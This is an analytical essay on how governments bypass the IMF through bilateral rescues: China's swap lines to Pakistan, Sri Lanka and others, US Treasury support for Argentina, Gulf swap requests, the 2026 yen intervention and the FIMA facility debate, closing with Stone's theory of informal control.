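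Rescue loans of this kind protect the lender's own banks. Horn and colleagues show that the countries with the largest Chinese debts received the most rescue money. But they ranked the countries by total borrowing, which puts large economies near the top, and large economies need larger rescues anyway. The United States had a similar motive in its own rescues. Horn and colleagues note that the US Treasury concentrated them on countries with large debts to American banks and exporters.

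A typical rescue loan from a Chinese bank costs 5 per cent a year, while the IMF charged about 2 per cent on its ordinary loans in the decade before the study. Such a gap is not unusual for a bilateral rescue. The US Treasury's longer loans to Mexico in 1995 also cost about twice as much as the IMF's.

### Pakistan

Pakistan borrowed from China to cover shortages of foreign currency well before the swap network existed. In 1997 and 1998 the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, placed three deposits with Pakistan's central bank, each for less than two years and at more than 8 per cent interest. Pakistan then defaulted on its foreign debts. The Bank of China kept renewing the deposits and received its first repayment of principal in 2008 and its last in 2011.

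The two central banks signed a swap agreement that December. In May 2013, with an election under way and the rupee weak, Pakistan quietly drew almost $600 million, according to a *Financial Times* article that Horn and colleagues quote. At the end of the month the government could report a balance of payments surplus. By early September a new government had signed an agreement with the IMF. The Chinese money thus covered the months before the IMF programme and made Pakistan's position look better than it was.

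Pakistan has drawn on the line every year since. It owed $4.7 billion in 2021 and $4.3 billion in 2025, both about 30 billion yuan at the exchange rates of the day, so the line has probably been fully drawn since at least 2021. Each renewal spares Pakistan a repayment but brings in no new money. Between 2013 and 2021, Pakistan also received $23 billion, counting renewals, from Chinese state banks and the agency that manages China's foreign reserves. In the same years it had to pay Chinese creditors $10.2 billion. Steil concludes that China is using its central bank to bail out its own lending institutions.

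Pakistan's reserves depend on money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. The reserves stood at about $16.4 billion on 27 March 2026, according to Geo News' *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia ink deal to extend $3bn deposit* (2026). Pakistan owed $4.3 billion on the Chinese swap, $3 billion on a Saudi deposit and $3.5 billion to the United Arab Emirates, together about two thirds of the reserves. The Emirati money was due for repayment in April, and Saudi Arabia offered another $3 billion that month. Pakistan's $7 billion IMF programme set a target of more than $18 billion in reserves by June, and a new deposit from a friendly government raises reported reserves as much as the same amount of export earnings.

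China also has a seat on the IMF's Board. In April 2026 Pakistan's finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, thanked his Chinese counterpart for the "constructive role" of China's director in Pakistan's dealings with the Fund, according to ARY News' *Pakistan appreciates China's continued support at IMF* (2026). In the same meeting he asked for a larger swap line.

### What the IMF has to work with

The IMF judges a borrower partly by its reserves, and drawing on a swap line inflates them. A country with $4 billion in reserves that spends $2 billion a month on imports can pay for two months of imports. If it draws $3 billion worth of yuan and keeps it, it reports $7 billion, or three and a half months. But it must repay the $3 billion within a year, so its net reserves, which subtract that debt, are still $4 billion. Mongolia's swap debt has at times exceeded its gross reserves, making its net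 reserves negative.

In some cases the country cannot spend the yuan either. Sri Lanka drew 10 billion yuan in December 2021, and its central bank later admitted to "conditionalities on usability". According to the researchers Umesh Moramudali and Thilina Panduwawala, whom Horn and colleagues cite, Sri Lanka could use the yuan freely only while its reserves covered three months of goods imports, about $4 billion. Its reserves at the end of that year were $3.1 billion. The drawing may have reassured some creditors for a few weeks, but Sri Lanka could not use it to pay them, and the country defaulted on 12 April 2022.

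Standard debt statistics miss most of this because they cover public debts with an original term of more than a year. A swap that a central bank renews for eight years still has a term of twelve months or less on paper. Since 2020 the World Bank has required governments to report swap debts that in practice last longer than a year, but few include them in their own public debt figures. *China's Overseas Lending*, an earlier study by Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch, found that hidden debts to China were especially large in about three dozen developing countries and distorted official surveillance and the price of government bonds.

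Even when the IMF knows how much a country owes China, it needs to know whether China will renew the lending. Suppose a country needs $10 billion for the coming year, and the IMF and other lenders provide exactly that. If a $4 billion swap also falls due that year and Beijing wants it repaid, the country is $4 billion short, and much of the IMF's money would in effect go to China. The IMF therefore asks major creditors for assurances before it lends. In Mongolia's case, the People's Bank of China promised to extend the swap line for three more years, which Horn and colleagues say played an important part in making an IMF programme possible. They also warn that such pledges do not always materialise. A written promise is better evidence than the assumption about bank renewals that IMF staff relied on in Korea, but requiring one lets the creditor decide when the programme can start.

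Chinese and IMF lending sometimes depend on each other. A 2018 amendment to Argentina's swap agreement allowed the People's Bank of China to refuse drawings if the IMF suspended or cancelled Argentina's loan. In 2023, Argentina used yuan from the swap line to pay the IMF.

### How this differs from American practice

Apart from that clause, China has not generally made an IMF programme a condition of its swaps. The Federal Reserve did not require one in 2008 either, but its borrowers were mostly rich countries. China lends to the kind of government that would otherwise go to the IMF. When the US Treasury lent to such governments, it usually did so alongside an IMF programme. China's swaps thus give these governments terms almost as free of conditions as those the Fed reserves for its closest partners, though at a much higher price.

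China also publishes far less than the United States. The Fed eventually released the transcript of its 2008 debate, and the US Treasury reports to Congress every month on the Exchange Stabilization Fund. But the People's Bank has answered critics at least once. When the rouble collapsed in late 2014, shortly after the bank had signed a swap with Russia, Chinese internet users complained that China would lose money. The bank explained on social media that it sets the exchange rate when a partner draws on the line, so earlier falls in the rouble did not matter.

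The third difference is the currency, which limits what China can do. The yuan ranks third among currencies used in payments and fifth in foreign exchange trading, according to the People's Bank (reported in etnet, 2026). A country that owes dollars to bondholders in New York has to exchange its yuan for dollars first, and may need Beijing's permission to do so. Argentina obtained that permission in a separate agreement in 2015. The state banks' rescue loans are mostly in dollars, which China, unlike the Fed, has to earn or borrow before it can lend them.

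### More money or weaker terms

Boston University's *Geopolitics on the Rise, IMF on the Decline* (2026) presents bilateral swaps as part of a safety net that no longer rests on the IMF alone. It identifies 19 such arrangements in 2025 but still finds persistent gaps in what countries can borrow in an emergency. For example, the Fed has added no emerging economy to its list of swap partners since 2008, so a country like Pakistan has no realistic chance of a Fed line. Mongolia and Pakistan both ended up in IMF programmes, so Chinese money has not always kept countries away from the IMF.

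Steil and Harding object that the swaps cost far more than loans from the Fed, the IMF or the World Bank. This is a weak complaint on the borrowers' behalf, since governments chose the swaps knowing the price. But a government that pays 5 per cent when the IMF charges 2 is probably paying to avoid the IMF's conditions, or at least to postpone them. That supports Steil's more serious charge, that the swaps let governments put off necessary changes by financing their reserves with borrowed money.

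Sri Lanka is the clearest example. It borrowed $3.8 billion from China in balance of payments support between 2018 and 2021, including the swap, and over roughly the same period used its reserves to repay about $3 billion of international bonds. By June 2022 it had less than $400 million left. If it had defaulted earlier, it would probably have had more to spend on imports, and the bondholders it repaid in full would have shared the losses. The IMF made much the same mistake in Greece, but there other creditors could read the staff's doubts about the debt. Sri Lanka's creditors could see the reserves but not the conditions attached to them. This secrecy is the strongest argument against the Chinese lines as they now work. China could remove most of it, without lending less, by publishing each drawing and its terms.

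Borrowers now approach several lenders at once. In September 2026 Aurangzeb said Pakistan would request a bigger Chinese swap line when the current one expires in 2027, according to The Standard's *Pakistan eyes bigger China swap line, expects US financing decision soon*. An IMF team was due the following week to review Pakistan's programme. He was also waiting for Washington to answer his request for a $10 billion exchange stabilisation facility. When a reporter asked whether seeking money from both powers at once was a problem, he called it an "and-and" discussion.

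## Argentina, the Gulf states and Japan, 2025 to 2026

Pakistan had some reason to hope that Washington would agree. Before October 2025, the US Treasury had last used the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) to support a foreign government in 2002, when it gave Uruguay a $1.5 billion credit. In the ten months from October 2025, it offered Argentina $20 billion, considered swap requests from governments in the Middle East and Asia, and bought Japanese yen. None of this needed a vote of the IMF's Executive Board. The sharpest dispute was within the American government, over whether the Treasury could involve the Federal Reserve in such operations.

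### The peso before the October elections

Argentina has defaulted on its debt nine times since 1816 and has had an IMF programme for more than half its years as a member, according to the Congressional Research Service. Javier Milei, a libertarian, became president in December 2023, after a year in which inflation passed 200 per cent. He devalued the peso by half, cut the number of ministries by nearly half and in 2024 ran the first budget surplus in more than a decade. After a recession in the first half of that year, growth returned and inflation fell.

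The exchange rate was still a problem. In April 2025 Argentina and the IMF concluded a four-year, $20 billion programme, in which Argentina promised to move to letting the market set the rate. For the time being, the government let the peso move only within a band, and the central bank bought pesos with its foreign currency whenever the rate neared the band's weaker limit. Milei's government feared that a faster fall would raise prices. That would also have raised the peso cost of Argentina's debt, more than half of which was in foreign currencies.

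By August Argentina had missed the programme's target for reserves, and the IMF granted a waiver. Milei's approval ratings then fell before the congressional elections of 26 October, and investors worried that a bad result would end his reforms. In September the central bank sold more than $1.1 billion in three days. It held about $40 billion in foreign currency but owed nearly as much, so it had much less available to sell.

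### The Treasury's offer

On 9 October, seventeen days before the vote, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on X that the ESF would provide a $20 billion swap line to Argentina's central bank and that the Treasury had bought pesos directly. An outright purchase is riskier than a swap because it has no second trade at a fixed rate.

The $20 billion was a ceiling. In *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026), published by the central-banking think tank OMFIF, the former Treasury official Mark Sobel describes the Argentine deal as a framework agreement under which the two sides must negotiate each drawing. The Treasury has a similar $9 billion framework with Mexico, but Mexico has never used it. The Treasury probably announced the Argentine deal to calm investors without spending much, as with Korea's second line of defence in 1997.

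By the end of October, Argentina had drawn $2.5 billion of its $20 billion swap line with the US Treasury. The Treasury provided another $872 million that month through transactions in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), which its Exchange Stabilization Fund holds and which IMF members can trade with each other by agreement. The IMF created SDRs, but its directors had no say in this use of them.

Bessent also tried to raise $20 billion from private investors, which brought the headline value of the American package to $40 billion. About $3.4 billion of it had reached Argentina by the end of October, not counting any pesos the Treasury bought directly. By late November, three American banks were reportedly considering a contribution of about $5 billion.

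Milei's party did better than some pollsters had predicted. It became the largest bloc in the lower house and the second largest in the senate, and Argentine markets rose. In January 2026 Bessent announced that Argentina had repaid its drawing in full and that the Treasury had made a profit.

### The IMF and China on the sidelines

The IMF had already lent Argentina as much as the Treasury was offering, and the American money did not replace the IMF's programme. But the two lenders' aims for the exchange rate differed somewhat, since the programme was meant to lead to a floating peso, while the Treasury's dollars helped the government keep the peso within its limits until the election. The IMF also had little room to do more, because Argentina already accounted for an unusually large share of its lending.

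The Treasury had traditionally lent from the ESF as a short-term bridge to an IMF loan. In Argentina the IMF loan came first, and the Treasury stepped in when that loan proved insufficient. The Congressional Research Service judged in December that the undrawn part of the American line was Argentina's main source of foreign currency. The IMF's assessment of whether Argentina could meet its payments therefore depended on a decision by Bessent, as the IMF had depended on Beijing's renewals in Mongolia and elsewhere.

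Argentina also depended on China. The activated part of its Chinese swap line, which it could spend, shrank by about $2 billion during 2025, close to the amount it drew from the United States.

The evidence that Washington paid Argentina to leave the Chinese swap line is only circumstantial. When Milei visited the White House on 14 October, Bessent complained about Chinese-linked "ports, military bases, and observation facilities" in Argentina. American officials reportedly also urged Milei's government to favour American over Chinese investors in critical minerals and telecommunications. Nothing published shows that the Treasury asked for a cut in the swap.

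### What Congress could find out

Neither government published the agreement. The Treasury did not say how long the line would last, and the published figures do not include the interest rate, collateral or policy conditions. The amount drawn became public because the Treasury has to issue monthly statements on the ESF.

Members of Congress had several objections:

- Argentina competes with American farmers, especially in soya, and the administration was also considering more imports of Argentine beef.
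- A country that had defaulted nine times might do so again, at the expense of American taxpayers.
- The loan interfered in a foreign election.
- It rewarded private investors who had bought Argentine assets.
- Congress had not seen the terms.

An example with invented figures illustrates the complaint about investors. Suppose a fund owns 1.45 billion pesos and expects the currency to fall from 1,450 to 1,800 to the dollar. If the central bank is still buying pesos at 1,450, the fund can sell for $1 million. After the fall, it would get about $806,000. The central bank loses the other $194,000, and if it borrowed its dollars from the Treasury, each such sale makes repayment slightly less likely. Argentina did repay the Treasury in 2025, but an investor who sold in October still got a better price than the market would have given without the support.

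Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, wrote to Bessent about Argentina on 22 September, before he announced the line. One Senate bill would have barred using the ESF for Argentina, and three House bills would have redirected the money to domestic purposes. None had passed by the end of December.

The Congressional Research Service listed milder changes. Congress could make the President explain an ESF loan after one or two months instead of six, require a briefing within a week of any new arrangement, or require its own approval for loans above a certain size. The first change would matter in cases like Argentina's, which drew funds in October and repaid them by January. The whole episode, including the election, was over before the six-month requirement could apply.

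### Argentina compared with Mexico

The Argentine line was the same size as the ESF loan to Mexico in 1995, which makes the differences easy to see.

| | Mexico, 1995 | Argentina, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered from the ESF | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Drawn | $13.5 billion by December 1995 | $2.5 billion by the end of October |
| IMF loan | $17.8 billion, announced the same day | $20 billion, agreed six months earlier |
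| Security | oil export revenue | none disclosed |
| Policy conditions | IMF programme, and Treasury approval of each use | none disclosed |
| Elections | five months after a presidential vote | seventeen days before a congressional vote |

The case for systemic risk was much weaker for Argentina in 2025 than it had been for Mexico. Mexico was a large American trading partner, and its crisis had hit share prices in Brazil and Argentina within days. The Congressional Research Service notes that Argentina's earlier crises have generally not spread to the United States or the world economy. Bessent's argument was strategic. He said a stable Argentina would help "anchor a prosperous Western Hemisphere", though he also called the success of Milei's reforms "of systemic importance".

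This argument is more defensible than his critics allowed. The law does not limit the ESF to preventing financial contagion, and officials had always weighed politics too, including migration from Mexico in 1995. The economic case for lending was also plausible. Argentina had a budget surplus and an IMF programme, and investors were selling partly because they feared the election result, so a lender who expected the reforms to survive the vote could reasonably supply dollars for a few weeks. Milei did well in the election and Argentina repaid the small sum it had borrowed, so the operation worked on the Treasury's own terms.

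It is less clear that the loan caused the markets to rise. They rose after the election result, which might have been the same without the Treasury's dollars. Argentina kept its exchange-rate policy after the election, but there were still doubts about whether it could afford it. The peso was still close to its weaker limit at the end of the year, and Argentina had large debt payments to make over the next three years.

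The timing of the American support for Argentina is harder to defend, because President Trump appeared to make it depend on a good election result for Milei's party. Reuters quoted him as saying that he would not "waste our time" with Argentina otherwise. When the United States lent to Mexico in 1995, Mexico's president had already won his election and had almost six years left in office. Trump's remark probably also made the financial problem worse, because it gave investors another reason to sell pesos whenever a poll went badly for Milei.

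Mexico's terms were harsh, but they gave the US Treasury some protection, and Congress and its auditors could examine them. Argentina may have accepted similar terms in private. As long as the agreement stays secret, outsiders can judge it only by the fact that Argentina repaid the money.

### The Gulf states ask for a line

Other governments soon asked for similar help. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Bessent said that the United States was considering requests for swap lines from several unnamed countries in the Middle East and Asia. In May the United Arab Emirates announced that it was discussing a swap line (Bove 2026, *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool*, Fortune).

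The Emirates wanted more than the Argentine arrangement. Their trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, named the five central banks that have permanent swap lines with the Federal Reserve and suggested that his country was aiming for the same. He called it "an elite matter" and said it was "not about bailing out."

Sobel agreed that the Emirates did not need a bailout and thought this was the best reason to refuse. They have plenty of their own money. If they needed dollars quickly, they could exchange their US Treasury bonds for cash at the Fed's FIMA facility. They might also qualify for the short-term credit line that the IMF created in 2020 for well-run countries. Only Chile, which the Fed turned away in 2008, has taken it up.

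Sobel called a Fed swap line for the Emirates "an absolute non-starter". The Fed's lines for emerging economies in 2008 and 2020 were responses to a worldwide shortage of dollars, and he saw no such shortage in May 2026. He thought the Emirates wanted a public sign of American support while Iran was attacking them, which a swap line would provide much as a visit from an aircraft carrier would.

Sobel was less categorical about the Treasury. The statute gives the Secretary so much latitude that a lawyer could construct a justification for an ESF line. The fund's liquid assets are limited, but its whole balance sheet exceeds $200 billion, and Sobel thought the Treasury could mobilise it quickly in an extreme case. He worried that if a rich country got a line as a mark of friendship, poorer friends would ask for the same, and the Treasury would have to choose among them. Investors might then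 sell the currencies of those it refused.

The FOMC had the same worry in October 2008, when its members asked what they would tell Chile. The Fed at least had criteria to point to, though it applied them roughly. When the test is friendship, a rejection is a judgment on the applicant's relations with the United States, which is harder to accept than being told that its economy is too small.

No Gulf state had reached a deal by mid-June, according to Bove.

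### The Peterson Institute's red line

On 15 June, researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an independent think tank in Washington, published an analysis of swap lines granted for geopolitical reasons. They argued that a president who wants to reward an ally with dollars should use the Treasury's ESF, which is limited in size and has long served foreign policy. In their view, the Federal Reserve should lend only to deal with dollar shortages that threaten financial stability.

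Congress gave the Fed the power to create dollars and independence from the White House so that it could control inflation and stop panics. If the Treasury could direct Fed lending to friendly governments, a president could pay for foreign policy without asking Congress for money or being limited by the size of the ESF. The Peterson researchers wrote that the Treasury would cross a red line if it were "effectively to commandeer the Fed's balance sheet".

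They also thought it would harm the dollar, because "the demand for dollars" would fall along with the supply of unpoliticised lending. Foreign banks and governments borrow and save in dollars partly because they expect the Fed to supply more in a crisis. If that supply depends on being on good terms with the President, governments will want to hold and owe fewer dollars.

The second argument is plausible but so far lacks evidence. Countries already knew in 2008 that the Fed chose its partners with advice from the State Department, and India and Chile had no reason to count on the Fed afterwards. Yet Patterson's *The Dollar Boomerang Threat* cites Bank for International Settlements figures showing that the dollar was on one side of more than 89 per cent of all currency trades in 2025. A government that dislikes the Fed's choices has few good currencies to switch to.

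The first argument is stronger, but the proposed remedy has a drawback. A foreign loan gets less scrutiny at the ESF than anywhere else in the American government. The Fed publishes transcripts after five years and its committee members can vote no, while the Treasury Secretary needs only the President's approval. Sending political swaps to the ESF would protect the Fed, but it would not help a member of Congress find out the terms on which the Treasury lent to Argentina.

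Kevin Warsh, whom Trump appointed as the Fed's new chairman, promised at his confirmation hearing in April to protect the Fed's independence over interest rates. On international finance, however, he said that Fed officials "are not entitled to the same special deference" and that the Fed would work with the administration and Congress. He may have meant only that the Fed should listen to the State Department, as it did in 2008. But his statement leaves open who decides if the administration and the Fed disagree, and that question soon arose over the yen.

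### Buying yen with euros

In late July 2026 a dollar cost nearly 164 yen, the most in about forty years. Japan had spent reserves to support the yen earlier in the year, but the effect lasted only weeks.

The yen was weak mainly because of the gap in interest rates. The Bank of Japan's rate was 1 per cent, while the Fed's was between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent. An investor could borrow 164 million yen, change them into $1 million and earn the difference, about 2.6 percentage points a year. Traders call this a carry trade, and it pushes the yen down because investors sell yen to enter it. They can lose money if the yen rises. At 155 to the dollar, repaying the same loan takes $1.058 million, a loss of more than two years' interest gains. Intervention is meant to frighten such investors into closing their positions, which means buying yen.

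On Friday 31 July, Japan's finance ministry bought yen again, and the US Treasury joined in. The United States had not bought yen alongside Japan since 1998. On the Treasury's behalf, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sold euros from the ESF for yen through Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. This account comes from Senator Warren's 13 August letter to Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The Treasury did not say how much it had spent. The best clue was a press photograph of what seemed to be Bessent's notepad, showing a reminder to buy $5 billion to $10 billion of yen. Sobel, in OMFIF's *Japan’s yen intervention and unusual US support* (2026), repeated that range and put Japan's purchases at about $75 billion, but called both figures guesswork.

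Before this operation, the United States had intervened in currency markets only twice this century, to buy euros in 2000 and to sell yen after Japan's earthquake in 2011. Both times it acted with the rest of the G7, and the Fed and the Treasury each put up half the money. In 2026 the G7 did not act together, and the Fed put up nothing. The Fed took care to record in the minutes of its September meeting that the New York Fed had acted "purely as fiscal agent" with the Treasury's funds.

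The other change was that neither the Treasury nor the Fed warned the ECB before the Treasury sold euros. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, reportedly did not speak to Bessent until afterwards. Western central banks had told each other about such operations in advance for decades. A sale of $10 billion or less would hardly move the euro, so the ECB lost little besides the chance to be consulted. In the 1990s, European governments complained that the Americans settled rescues with a few G7 officials before the IMF's Board could discuss them, but in 2026 the Treasury did not consult even all of that smaller group.

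In *Undervalued Asian currencies*, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel asks whether the operation marked a break with American unilateralism. He calls it a three-country operation because it extended to purchases of Korean won at the start of August. He notes that Bessent had spoken of friendly relations with Japan, but that many observers inferred a domestic motive.

### Why Washington cared about the yen

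Japan held about $1.1 trillion of US government bonds, more than any other country. To buy yen, it has to sell dollars, which it holds mostly in those bonds. Large Japanese sales would have added to the supply of bonds on the market when the yield on 30-year US bonds was already at its highest since 2007. Higher yields raise borrowing costs for the US government and American home buyers.

A second danger was that the Japanese government's huge pension fund would hold more Japanese bonds and fewer foreign ones, as Japanese officials had suggested earlier in the summer. Patterson, an investor and researcher writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this must have caught Bessent's attention, because he had repeatedly said he wanted the ten-year Treasury yield down to 3 per cent. It had risen from 4.1 to 4.6 per cent that year. Japan had also promised to invest some $550 billion in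 the United States to avoid higher tariffs, and companies making those investments may have to sell yen. Brad Setser, also at the Council, likewise suggests in *Why the U.S. Intervened to Prop Up Japan's Yen* that the operation may have had more to do with American bonds than with the yen.

This also helps explain why the Treasury sold euros instead of dollars. If it had sold dollars, it might have had to sell some of the ESF's American bonds first, and it would have looked as if it wanted a weaker dollar while inflation was high.

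Bessent gave a different reason, that a falling yen could drag down other Asian currencies. That is possible, but Sobel saw no disorder in the market, where traders could still buy and sell yen easily and prices were not swinging wildly. The yen was weak because Japan kept interest rates low and planned to spend more, and neither policy changed that week. Most economists think intervention in a large market has a lasting effect only when policy changes too. The yen rose from 164 to 155 to the dollar but had lost half of that gain by mid-August.

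### The $60 billion limit

On 2 August, Bessent wrote on X that the Fed's FIMA facility was "an important backstop" and that he would like it to be "upsized in the coming months". Each central bank can borrow up to $60 billion from the facility. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the government planned to use it to pay for future interventions.

An example shows the difference from an ordinary intervention. If Japan wants to sell $60 billion for yen, it can raise the dollars in two ways.

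1. Japan sells $60 billion of American bonds to private investors and uses the proceeds to buy yen. The number of dollars in the banking system stays the same, but investors have to absorb the bonds, and yields probably rise.
2. Japan keeps the bonds, pledges them to the Fed and receives $60 billion that the Fed has just created. It sells those dollars for yen, and they end up in commercial banks' accounts at the Fed. No bonds reach the market, but the Fed's balance sheet has grown by $60 billion.

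Unlike the dollars that central banks lent out in 2008, these dollars would not come back, so Japan would have to renew the loan every day until it sold the bonds after all or found dollars elsewhere.

The Fed could offset the extra dollars by selling $60 billion of its own bonds, but private investors would then have to absorb those bonds, which Bessent wanted to avoid. If the Fed did nothing, its balance sheet would be larger because Japan wanted a stronger yen. The arrangement helps the Treasury only if the Fed accepts the larger balance sheet.

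*The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 22 August 2026), a commentary by economists, objects that a higher limit would hand "short-term control of the Fed's balance sheet to a foreign government", at the request of the US Treasury Secretary and in the least visible way available. Japan would decide when to borrow and how much, up to the new limit. The economists found no sign that the Fed had ever meant the facility to finance currency intervention.

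Maurice Obstfeld wrote for the Peterson Institute on 11 August that the facility was not designed to hold down American borrowing costs by helping foreign governments manage exchange rates, unless financial stability was in immediate danger. The Mexican rescue had drawn a similar objection. At the Fed's meeting of 31 January and 1 February 1995, Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that the Fed's part in the package was legal, but he thought lending to Mexico was a matter for the government's budget, not monetary policy. "I guess I just see it as a raid on our independence," he said.

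Bessent had some good arguments for a larger FIMA limit. He told CNBC that raising it would be reasonable because the bond market had grown since the Fed set up the facility, according to Reuters' *US Treasury’s Bessent* (2026). The loans are also safe, since the Fed holds American government bonds as collateral. And FIMA exists to keep foreign central banks from dumping those bonds, which Bessent feared Japan would do.

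The disagreement is about whether there was an emergency. In March 2020 the bond market was struggling to absorb any sales, whereas in August 2026 it was working, but at higher yields than the Treasury wanted. If high yields are enough to justify Fed lending, the Treasury could make a similar request in most years, and the Fed would find each request harder to refuse than the last.

The existing limit might well matter in practice. Atsushi Mimura, Japan's top currency official, said that FIMA was only one tool and that its limit did not restrict intervention, according to Reuters' *Atsushi Mimura, responsable de la politique monétaire japonaise, affirme que les limites*. He was right that Japan can always sell bonds. But if Japan spent about $75 billion around the end of July, that operation alone would have exceeded the limit by $15 billion. Japan did not draw on the facility for that operation.

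Bessent could also have raised the money himself. *Why Bessent Is Leaning on the Fed*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, points out that the Treasury can sell short-term debt and pass the proceeds through the ESF. But that debt would be public and limited, so traders betting against the yen would fear the Fed more. Derek Tang, an analyst who follows the Fed, thought it odd that Bessent made the request publicly when he speaks to Warsh regularly, and suggested that it might be a way to pressure the other FOMC members.

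### The Fed's answer

Warsh has given different answers about where the Fed's independence ends. Before his confirmation, he told senators in writing that the Fed is most independent when it sets interest rates and less so elsewhere. At a hearing in July, nobody asked him about FIMA, but he said that the Fed's permanent swap lines were part of monetary policy, which would put them within its independence.

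Warsh has held his ground on interest rates. On 16 September the FOMC voted unanimously to raise them by a quarter of a point, although Trump had wanted lower rates and had threatened to cut trade with some countries if the Fed raised them. Trump said he had told Warsh beforehand to "do what you want". When a reporter asked about the trade threat, Warsh said that the Fed stays in its lane and that "independence is a two-way street", according to The Korea Times' *'In our lane'* (2026). That principle would protect the Fed from the Treasury, but it could equally justify deferring to the Treasury on exchange rates.

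The three members of the Foreign Currency Subcommittee (the Fed's chairman, its vice chair and the president of the New York Fed) can raise the FIMA limit. The full FOMC could take the decision back if a majority objected. A Fed spokesman declined to comment on Bessent's request in early August, and the limit was still $60 billion on 22 August.

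## What the cases share and how they are explained

The table below covers how each of the seven decisions came about.

| Case | Form of bypass | Who decided | Time to decision | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold window, 1971 | outside | Nixon, with about ten advisers | 54 hours, on a plan three months old | none; the United States stopped paying out gold |
| Mexico, 1995 | alongside, then steering | Clinton, Rubin and Summers; Camdessus for the IMF | one night, after six weeks of crisis | ESF, $20 billion; IMF, $17.8 billion |
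| Korea and Indonesia, 1997–98 | steering | G7 finance ministries and IMF management | Korea: 13 days from request to vote | mainly the IMF; neither borrower drew on other governments' reserve pledges |
| Federal Reserve swap lines, 2008 | outside | FOMC, after advice from the Treasury and State Departments | one afternoon for the four emerging economies | dollars that the Fed created |
| Greece, 2010 | steering | euro-area governments, European Commission, ECB and IMF management | about six weeks from invitation to vote | IMF, €30 billion; euro area, €80 billion |
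| China's lending, since 2009 | outside | People's Bank of China and state banks | unpublished | new yuan; state banks' dollars |
| Argentina, Gulf states and Japan, 2025–26 | outside, but alongside the IMF in Argentina | Bessent | Argentina: a few weeks | ESF |

The next table covers the grounds for each decision and what followed.

| Case | Criteria | Who was excluded | Legal challenge | What the institution did next |
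|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold window, 1971 | none | IMF, Congress, State Department, foreign governments | GATT working party found the surcharge in breach | legalised floating, 1978 |
| Mexico, 1995 | Rubin's judgement that the loan would stabilise exchange rates | most IMF directors; Congress had no vote | GAO review found it lawful | Emergency Financing Mechanism, 1995 |
| Korea and Indonesia, 1997–98 | "exceptional circumstances", undefined | smaller shareholders | none reported | new type of loan, 1997; written criteria for large loans, 2002 |
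| Federal Reserve swap lines, 2008 | size, prudent policy, likely effect | at least seven applicants | none reported | quick credit line the next day, which no country used |
| Greece, 2010 | four written criteria, one of them changed by the vote itself | directors from outside Europe | case against the later ESM treaty, lost in 2012 | reused the exemption, then repealed it in 2016 |
| China's lending, since 2009 | unpublished | IMF Board, the borrowers' other creditors | none reported | asks creditors for assurances before it lends |
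| Argentina, Gulf states and Japan, 2025–26 | strategic value for Argentina; probably American bond yields for Japan | Congress; the ECB, over the yen | bills in Congress, none passed by December 2025 | continued Argentina's programme |

In nearly every case, a few finance officials or central bankers made the decision before any larger body voted, if one voted at all. China may be an exception, since outsiders cannot tell who approves its rescues.

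The officials who decided quickly usually had time to think beforehand. The Treasury had drafted its plan for the gold window in May 1971, and a senator suggested lending to Mexico from the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) weeks before Clinton did it. In 2010 the IMF's management spent days considering a change to the lending rule before its directors saw the text. A lack of time can excuse what these officials failed to do on the last night, but not what they failed to do in the weeks before.

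States that lent outside the IMF mostly used money that no legislature had to approve, and the source of the money limited the size of the rescue. The US Treasury offered Mexico $20 billion from its Exchange Stabilization Fund and offered Argentina the same amount thirty years later, while the Federal Reserve's loans passed $580 billion. The euro area is an exception, because national parliaments had to approve the guarantees behind its rescue fund.

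None of the legal challenges reversed a decision. After five of the seven cases, the IMF changed its rules or created a new kind of loan. Legalised floating, the Emergency Financing Mechanism and the 2008 credit line brought the Fund closer to what the United States had already done, but the 2002 criteria and the 2016 repeal were meant to make the next exception harder.

The Argentine and Japanese operations differ from the rest because neither responded to a crisis that was clearly spreading. China's case differs in another way, because China bypasses the IMF without taking control of it.

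### Stone's theory

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone explains why weaker countries would belong to the IMF if the United States can override it. He argues that formal rules govern ordinary times, but informal power lets the leading state take control when its stakes are high, and the other members accept this as long as it stays rare. In *Conclusions*, the book's last chapter, he adds that informal procedures mainly serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect weak ones.

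The argument is that most of the IMF's big shareholders want stable currencies, sound budgets and open markets, so they let the staff run ordinary programmes. They disagree about when to make exceptions, because sometimes a borrower matters to one of them for reasons unrelated to finance.

The United States also has an outside option, meaning what it can achieve without the institution. If the rules bound it even in emergencies it cared greatly about, it would act alone more often, and the other members would lose much of the benefit of its membership. So they let it take temporary control. The United States has a reason to hold back, because the Fund is useful to it only while other countries trust the Fund.

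Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, compares the United States, which has 17 per cent of the IMF's votes, to a minority shareholder who controls a company because the other owners do not bother to take part. Only the managing director can propose a loan, and the Board cannot amend it, so a government that persuades the managing director beforehand has little need to win an argument in the Board. By the time a programme reaches the directors, it has the approval of the management and of "the shareholders that choose to participate" (Stone 2011, *Conditionality under IMF programs*).

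Secrecy helps the United States too. Directors do not see the instructions IMF negotiators take with them or the reports they bring back, but the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled. In a talk about the book, reported by the academic network PONARS Eurasia, Stone said that governments opposed to a proposal usually abstain, as five European directors did over Mexico. He also said Belgium had more influence in the Fund than China because it took part more actively.

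The theory also predicts how much power states will give an institution in the first place. If a strong member may take it over, weaker members will give it wide powers only where they expect to agree with that member in the long run. Stone uses this to explain why the IMF can write its own loan conditions while the World Trade Organization can only rule on disputes under existing agreements. In trade, members expect their interests to keep conflicting.

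### When overriding the rules pays

Stone's book contains a formal model, and the example here is a simpler one with invented figures. Suppose the institution is worth 200 points to the leading state over the long run, and each override makes the other members more likely to abandon it. The expected loss from an override is the added chance of a breakup multiplied by what the leading state would lose in one.

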